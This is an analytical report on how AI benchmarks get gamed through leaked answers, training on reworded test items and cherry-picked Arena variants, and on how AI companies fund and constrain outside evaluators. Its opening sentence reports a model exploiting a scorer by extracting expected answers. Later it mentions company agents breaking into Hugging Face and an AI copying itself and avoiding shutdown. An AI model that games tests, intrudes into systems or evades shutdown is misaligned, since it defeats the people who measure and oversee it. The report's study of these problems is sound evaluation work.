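GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the scorer by extracting expected answers during METR's time-horizon runs. The other three ways of gaming a benchmark are harder to detect because the model's answers can look normal.

### SWE-bench Verified and answers already on the web

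SWE-bench Verified is prone to leaks because all 500 of its problems come from public code. Each is based on a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies tests it isn't shown. But the original repair is also public, in projects that many companies use as training data.

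OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or fixes. Claude quoted a comment from one fix word for word, and Gemini reproduced another problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

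GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem statement doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

Those 31 problems make up 6.2 percentage points of the maximum score. OpenAI gives no other measure of how much the leaks raised scores and doesn't report how many problems each model remembered. Its conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to the problems is plausible, but the published numbers don't establish it.

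The same audit found the faulty tests mentioned earlier, which lower scores. In 35.5 percent of the 138 problems OpenAI examined, the tests required a detail that the description didn't specify, such as a function's name. In 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the description never mentioned. OpenAI picked the 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lax would mostly belong to problems that models pass, and OpenAI didn't audit those.

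OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken.

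For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Another 25 percent or so had other faults, mostly ones that would make a good solution fail. If models failed all of that second group, the best possible score would be about 75 percent. The actual best was 80.3 percent, so a model must have passed some of them, either by guessing the hidden requirements or by already knowing them. In February, OpenAI had found some leaked material in Pro, but much less than in Verified.

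### Training on close imitations

Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for matching text, which misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that reword a test item's task or pose a more general task that includes it. They could do this for Olmo 3 because its developers publish the training data.

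The team searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1 percent of the data from the first. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76 percent of the problems in a set from the contest site CodeForces. No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates. Nearly half of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, also appeared word for word in the training data. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error, which outsiders could not have found if the training data had been secret.

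To measure the effect, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It stayed flat on a related benchmark, although Olmo scored so close to chance there that a small gain would have been hard to detect. Training on text that covered similar subjects but did not duplicate the questions had almost no effect on MuSR accuracy.

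Accuracy on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points even when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the team estimated for real data. But the team had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data and had to generate them, so the result shows that duplicates at that rate can raise scores, not that they raised any published MuSR score. The gain was smaller on MBPP, where training on duplicates of half the benchmark raised accuracy on the other half by 7 points.

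The MuSR result is a problem for testers who rely on held-out sets. A model trained on imitations of the test questions would do equally well on the public and held-out halves, so comparing its scores on the two would not reveal that training.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, treat tailoring training examples to SWE-bench as an implicit form of gaming. Whether it counts as gaming depends on what the score is supposed to show. A company that wants its model to repair Python code has good reason to train it on Python repairs. The resulting score is fair evidence that the model can do such repairs, but poor evidence for a forecast that AI will soon handle unfamiliar engineering or research.

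### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena, run by the organisation LMArena, has no fixed questions that could leak. Anyone can enter a prompt, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with score $s_A$ beats one with score $s_B$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

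A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 percent of the votes.

Before releasing a model, a company can have several versions tested in the Arena under false names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. A company could release the best-scoring variant and leave the other scores unpublished.

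This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because chance gives some of them too many votes. With n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes. Statistical tables give the expected maximum of N normally distributed errors, and multiplying it by the standard error gives the average gain from luck:

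| Equal variants tested | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose which copy to publish benefits from this noise.

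LMArena has the better case on the size of the effect. It estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. Singh's team simulated a much larger gain, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the simulation, points out that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ. It adds that choosing a variant people really prefer is not an error, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

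The part of the gain due to luck shrinks as new votes come in. LMArena first proposed to label some scores "provisional" until a released model had 2,000 fresh votes. If the 3,000 votes from private testing still counted, three-fifths of the lucky gain would then remain, or about 8 of the 13 points from testing 27 variants. Counting only the fresh votes would remove all of it.

Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address companies cherry-picking the best variant and withholding the other scores. Singh's team had asked LMArena to publish every score. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025, says that every company may test several variants, subject to capacity, and that LMArena shares the results privately with the company.

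Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena in April 2025, and users who tried it were puzzled because it didn't seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the Arena version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one available to the public. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Arena score was deceptive in a way that ordinary selection is not, because nobody outside Meta could use the model that had earned it.

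Arena participants can also train on what its users ask. LMArena shares conversation data with the makers of the unreleased models it tests, and it says this helps them improve their models. When Singh's team raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena correctly notes that this doesn't measure the gain on the Arena itself, since ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and has another model judge the answers.

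### Comparing public questions with new ones

Testers can measure how much a model has memorised by writing new questions in the style of a public benchmark and comparing its scores on the two sets. GSM1k, an early example from 2024, contains over a thousand new problems that researchers at Scale AI commissioned to match the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

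Such comparisons need many questions. If a model's true score is 60 percent on two sets of 200 questions, chance alone will produce a gap of 10 points or more about one time in twenty. With 1,000 questions in each set, chance will produce a gap of about 4 points or more equally often. The new questions may also be harder, as the private games in ARC-AGI-3 seem to be. Testers can check this by running a model whose training ended before the public questions appeared. If that model shows the same gap, the cause is difficulty and not memorisation.

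The most prominent recent change of this kind, by Artificial Analysis, is harder to interpret. The company, which tests models and combines the results into an index, has been replacing public tests with private ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it was adding private test sets "to prevent gaming", and it dropped a science test on which models were already scoring near the maximum. Version 5 of the index, released on 28 October, gives 60 percent of its weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers.

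ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 in version 5 of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, although its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. ITHome concludes that the new version removed gains that developers had made by optimising for public questions.

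The scores on individual tests don't support that explanation well. If open-weight models had relied on leaked questions, they should have fallen furthest behind on the private tests. But the widest gaps were on HLE-Diamond, where Kimi scored 37 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 68, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Kimi scored 34 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63. Judging by the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, neither test is part of the private 60 percent. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, DeepSeek scored 28 percent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7.

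However, the two tests with the widest gaps are recent, so developers had little time to train on them. These tests could have exposed earlier overfitting even though their questions are public. But Kimi also came first, with a score of 67 percent, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another recent test outside the private 60 percent.

Even without leaks, harder tests may explain much of the change. On the S-shaped curve used earlier to illustrate floors and ceilings, a model one unit of ability behind the leader trails by about 8 points when the leader scores 95 percent, and by 23 points when the leader scores 50 percent. Version 5 also gives more weight to long agentic tasks, at which the open-weight models may be worse. To separate these explanations, Artificial Analysis would have to run the same models on public and private questions of the same type and difficulty.

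### What the defences cost

The easiest defence is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in every file. A developer can then find the files in its training data and delete them. OpenAI recommends that developers strictly filter for these strings and that testers password-protect the data they post. But someone can copy a question to another website without the string, and it doesn't catch reworded questions. It also works only if developers choose to filter for it.

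Private questions give stronger protection, but testers have to send them to the companies' servers to test most frontier models, as ARC Prize does with its semi-private games. Singh and colleagues note that a company that serves its own models can collect all the Arena prompts sent to them. Testers keep the answers to private questions secret, but a company could work them out, perhaps with a stronger model. Testers can run open-weight models on their own machines without sharing the questions, so private tests would favour closed models if companies misused the questions they receive. There is no evidence that this happened with version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index.

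Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. FutureHouse could estimate the share of wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam a few months after its release because most of the questions were public. FrontierMath kept nearly all of its problems private, and about 18 months passed before Epoch AI reported the scale of the benchmark's errors. A private test may also still be available to a company with an interest in the result, as FrontierMath was to OpenAI.

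Wohnig and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Before a test, its makers would publish a cryptographic hash of each question and answer, a short code that anyone can compute from the text but that doesn't reveal it. Afterwards they would release a random sample so that outsiders could check that the codes match and the questions are sound. This would expose a tester who changed an answer after seeing the results, but not one who gave a company the questions in advance.

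Their proposal also replaces a fixed share of the questions in every round and publishes the retired ones. LiveBench already adds new questions every month and releases them after use. This gives questions little time to leak and eventually lets outsiders inspect them. But a small team has to keep writing new questions, and each new set may be harder or easier than the last, which causes the same problem for trends as a new version of a benchmark.

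One-time tests such as olympiads go furthest in keeping models from seeing the questions in advance. Later models may have seen the solutions, though, so a forecaster who wants to measure progress has to compare results from different contests.

None of these defences stops a developer from training on imitations. To address that, testers need a different test of the same ability. For example, Guanghan Ning's puzzle games showed a much smaller gain for Claude Opus 5 than ARC-AGI-3 did.

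### Which way the errors bias a forecast

Gaming raises scores, so it makes forecasts of fast progress look better than they should. Tests that reject correct answers have the opposite effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the fast side gives an 80 percent chance of a score above some threshold and the slow side gives 10 percent. Suppose also that neither side has allowed for errors in the test, and that each kind of error, when present, has a 30 percent chance of changing the result, whichever side is right.

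| Error in the test | Bayes factor if the score is above the threshold | Bayes factor if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 0.22 |
| gaming may lift a low score over the threshold | 2.3 | 0.22 |
| flawed items may hold a high score below it | 8 | 0.47 |

If gaming turns 30 percent of failures into high scores, the chance of a high score rises from 80 to 86 percent if the fast side is right, and from 10 to 37 percent if the slow side is right. The ratio of the two chances falls from 8 to 2.3. For a reader who initially gave the fast view a 25 percent chance, a high score now raises that to 44 percent instead of 73. A low score is as informative as before, because only models that would have failed without gaming get one. Flawed test items make low scores less informative but don't affect how informative high scores are. On a benchmark with both problems, such as SWE-bench Verified, high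 and low scores are both weaker evidence.

Gaming distorts a trend if it grows over time, but not if it adds the same five points to every model's score. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that it is growing, because training sets have become thousands of times larger since 2020 and contain more material that resembles the tests. That would make progress look faster than it is. Saturation and faulty test items can also hide progress, so the net error may change direction as a benchmark ages.

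Some forecast questions resolve on the top published score on a named benchmark, however a company achieved it, so a good forecaster has to predict gaming and flaws in the benchmark as well as how capable the models will be. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than a model could get if it failed every flawed problem. The best model scored 74.5 percent. If it solved none of the flawed problems, it solved about 89 percent of the rest, and the missed forecast is weaker evidence about the pace of progress than it seemed.

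## Who pays outside evaluators and why they are believed

Readers can't inspect private test questions or rerun tests on unreleased models, so they often have to take an evaluator's word for a result. Evaluators in turn depend on others for money, computing credits, early access to models and the freedom to publish. AI companies decide who gets early access, give away many of the credits and can restrict publication by contract.

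### Where the money comes from

METR relies mainly on donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from their employees. Its donors include foundations, private individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months.

AI companies give METR free tokens. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR wrote that free computing and work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". One run of Epoch's Erdős benchmark costs about $20,000, so METR could probably now pay for many of its own tests with donations, but it would still need the companies to give it access to unreleased models.

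The donations with stated sums in Epoch AI's *Funders* total about $50 million since 2022, and about 96 percent of that came from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Epoch has also worked under contract for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it gains if the industry it measures does well. Epoch looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners, but its FrontierMath contract kept it from naming OpenAI without permission.

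In early 2025 Scale AI announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute under the title *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. That June, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for about $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale therefore helps test models made by its part-owner's competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have the best published scores on the Remote Labor Index, which Scale helps run, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism towards Meta.

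| Evaluator | Main source of money | What AI companies provide | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | donations, none from AI companies | tokens, unreleased models | varies by agreement |
| Epoch AI | donations, mostly from one foundation | some paid contracts | Epoch, with limits in the FrontierMath contract |
| ARC Prize | donations | early access to some models | ARC Prize |
| Scale AI | sales to AI developers; Meta owns 49% | customers and a large shareholder | Scale and its partners |
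| LMArena | investors and sales to AI developers | unreleased models | LMArena, which keeps scores of private variants confidential |
| University groups | salaries and grants | usually only public models | the researchers |

In 2025 ARC Prize's founders, Chollet and Knoop, started Ndea, an AI company that pursues general intelligence by a different route from large language models. Low scores for language models support their case for that route. ARC Prize's concession about GPT-6 Astra is more credible because it goes against this interest.

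University groups can work cheaply. The ETH Zurich team needed six olympiad problems, four judges and access to public models. But such groups can miss what companies have already achieved if they lack access to unreleased models, and this happened with the olympiad results of July 2025.

### The pressure to be mild

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since March 2023. Twelve came from partnerships with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. The list has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024. During that gap, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023.

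The best evidence that this dependence affects published work comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risk of AI agents operating inside companies without permission. METR explains that its need for good relations influenced the project's design and its own judgement calls. It rarely contested redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though it stands by its conclusions.

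Companies could also leave that project without anyone announcing it. Suppose ten companies take part in such a review, four have a serious problem, and two of those four withdraw. Readers then see the problem in two of eight companies and estimate the rate at 25 percent when it is really 40. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all appear in METR's report, but a reader can't tell whether another company dropped out.

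METR needed OpenAI to approve the text of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR wrote that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions or tone, but METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they edited their report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They also acknowledged that some of their judgements reflected a worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

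An evaluator's leniency towards a company can make AI progress look either faster or slower, because a company gains from a high score in mathematics but not from a finding that its model is dangerous. OpenAI argued for a harness that gave its model a higher score on ARC-AGI-3. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, which suited OpenAI, and based that conclusion partly on scores OpenAI had supplied. There is no evidence that METR was wrong. Still, evaluators' dependence on companies is likely to raise the results that companies can advertise and lower the ones that would require new safeguards.

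### Attention and beliefs about timelines

Evaluators who take no money from AI companies still need readers and donors, and an alarming or debunking result attracts more of both. There is little evidence that this affects the results, but its effect on how people present them is easier to see. The Apple team's title, *The Illusion of Thinking*, overstated what its puzzles could show, and some news headlines about ARC-AGI-3 compared scores from different sets of games. No one seems to have checked systematically whether tests that get more coverage are less reliable.

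Many people in the field also have strong views about the future of AI. METR says in its mission description that AI systems will probably at some point be able to do most of what people can do, and that humanity could lose control of them. Its technical staff includes Ajeya Cotra, who forecast where METR's own time horizon would be at the end of 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in a 2024 essay that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was plausible, gave Epoch $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark. Epoch says its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world.

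Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave a different reason for funding better tests of AI capabilities. Companies and governments were making safety commitments that apply only once a model passes some threshold, and someone has to measure whether it has. The foundation considered this approach compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation groups are not really independent of AI companies. It says these groups suit employees and funders who worry about human extinction but don't want to say so publicly. It also objects that evaluations move the burden of proof away from the companies.

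Shared beliefs are a reason to look for bias, but they don't prove it. METR published a trial in which AI slowed programmers down, a result that did not support forecasts of rapid automation. Bias in the choice of what to measure is harder to rule out. METR's main series covers software, where time horizons are far longer than for operating a computer by sight. A group with other expectations might have started with computer operation instead.

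### Disclosure, standards and the law

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum working conditions, which includes questions about access and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, used it to report on its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. According to NPR, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days under the standard. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio got four. SecureBio could disclose that it had rushed the test, but using the standard had not got it more time.

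Other disclosures are harder to use. METR reported that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. Readers who know this can be more careful, but they can't calculate how much to adjust the result. Excluding everyone with such ties would also make evaluators harder to find, because the field is small and few people have the skills.

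Miles Brundage, who made the wager with Marcus, founded the auditing institute AVERI, which refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI does accept computing credits from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding to pay for audits on a larger scale. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes starting such a fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body. A common fund would make it harder for one company to punish an unwelcome result by ending a contract. But the companies together could still cut the fund, and each would still control access to its models.

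In 2024, more than 200 researchers asked for a legal "safe harbor". ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* describes their concern that companies might ban or sue people who tested a model's safeguards without permission. The protection would most help university researchers with ordinary accounts. It would help less with testing models on mathematics problems, which rarely breaks any rule, and it wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models.

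Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR found no such law in September 2026, though the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators.

Government institutes don't need the companies' money but may need their cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Under the institute's later agreement with Scale AI, developers could have their models tested and choose whether to share the results with the institute. If developers share mainly the good results, the institute will think the models perform better than they do.

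### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The companies then negotiated with the evaluators over what they could publish. Two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

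Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. This table covers arrangements whose publication terms are at least partly known:

| Evaluator | Company | Access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | six people, similar to the company's own risk assessors | METR; Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
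| SecureBio | Anthropic | one chapter of a risk report | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | six people for four months, on agreed models and questions | Apollo; OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence |
| Transluce | OpenAI | six weeks, on tests of whether models behave as intended | Transluce, except results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | the inner workings of models in training | Goodfire, though its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

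METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of these. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and that METR may publicly challenge redactions without revealing the redacted material. But outsiders can't fully check METR's October assessment of the pace of progress, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

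Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer and should not, for example, hold its shares or receive its funding. Yet Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. There is a precedent for this concern in accounting. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it.

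Apollo can talk only to OpenAI employees whom the company authorises, although it may suggest names. It can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

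In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe OpenAI fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, the firings could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

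Forecasters disagree about how much AI speeds up research inside the companies. Public benchmarks can't settle this, but embedded evaluators could help. METR has started work on the question at Anthropic. OpenAI's first projects focus on whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't, so the projects are unlikely to show whether its claims about automated research are right.

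### Losing credibility and regaining it

The ETH Zurich group's findings became outdated when newer models mastered olympiad proofs, but the group hadn't made a mistake. The Apple team is more open to criticism because its evidence never supported its main conclusion. A forecaster whose dates slip has made an error, but the size of the error matters. Progress at about two-thirds of the pace in *AI 2027* would still be rapid.

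There is little direct evidence of how much such failures damage a reputation, but funding is a crude indicator. In October 2026, five months after disclosing the errors in FrontierMath, Epoch received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, its largest listed grant. METR raised its $71 million while it was correcting its curve fitting and struggling to measure the best models. Neither group seems to have lost its main supporters by admitting problems, though funders may have cared more about the growing importance of AI than about the errors.

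A correction is especially convincing when it goes against the interests of the people who publish it, as when METR's new curve fit lowered METR's most striking numbers. Corrections that improve a group's results may be just as accurate, but readers have more reason to ask for an outside check.

Evaluators are also more credible when they write down in advance what would count as failure. ARC Prize had done this for ARC-AGI-3, so it could hardly deny Astra's success. The terms of the Marcus–Brundage wager serve the same purpose, though they leave more for the judges to decide.

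Opponents can also look for a test together. In a project published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptical group's was 0.12 percent. They searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

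Neither group moved much towards the other, but the exercise showed that even a well-chosen test would leave most of their disagreement unresolved. This is useful to know before spending millions of dollars on a benchmark.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about the harness, but ARC Prize published Astra's results with both harnesses, so people can use the same data whichever harness they think is fairer. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam also responded to criticism with new data, by rechecking the subjects that FutureHouse had disputed.

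### Do hard benchmarks speed up AI progress?

Some people object to building hard benchmarks because a good test gives developers a target and shows them which changes bring them closer to it. A test with automatic scoring also provides part of the setup for reinforcement learning. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and later worked with Epoch on an audit of them, which suggests that it found the benchmark valuable, though perhaps partly for publicity.

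Epoch AI accepts that many of its projects may advance AI. It says that it chooses projects mainly to improve public understanding, and that decision-makers need to know where the technology is heading. It also tries to charge companies at least as much as industry consultants would, to avoid subsidising the companies' work.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much warning a benchmark gives and how much sooner it makes an ability arrive. Suppose an ability would arrive in 24 months without a benchmark and surprise everyone. With one, it arrives in 22 months, but the scores make it foreseeable after 14. Governments then have eight months to prepare instead of none. If nobody acts on the scores, the benchmark's only effect is that the ability arrives two months sooner.

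Another reply is that outsiders add little because large AI companies can write their own tests. This is plausible for coding, where companies have plenty of tasks and staff to check them, but less convincing for research mathematics, since OpenAI went to Epoch for problems.

The benchmark's effect also depends on what developers learn by aiming at it. If they mostly learn its format, as may have happened with ARC-AGI, the score rises much more than general ability does, so the benchmark does little to speed up AI but becomes a poor measure. If the training improves a broad ability, the score stays informative, and the objection that the benchmark speeds up AI is stronger.

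Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that models can improve without a target that is easy to score automatically. To measure how much benchmarks contribute to progress, researchers could track two similar abilities for a year, publishing a benchmark for one and testing the other in secret. They would need to keep the second test secret from AI companies too, which is difficult when the models run on those companies' servers.
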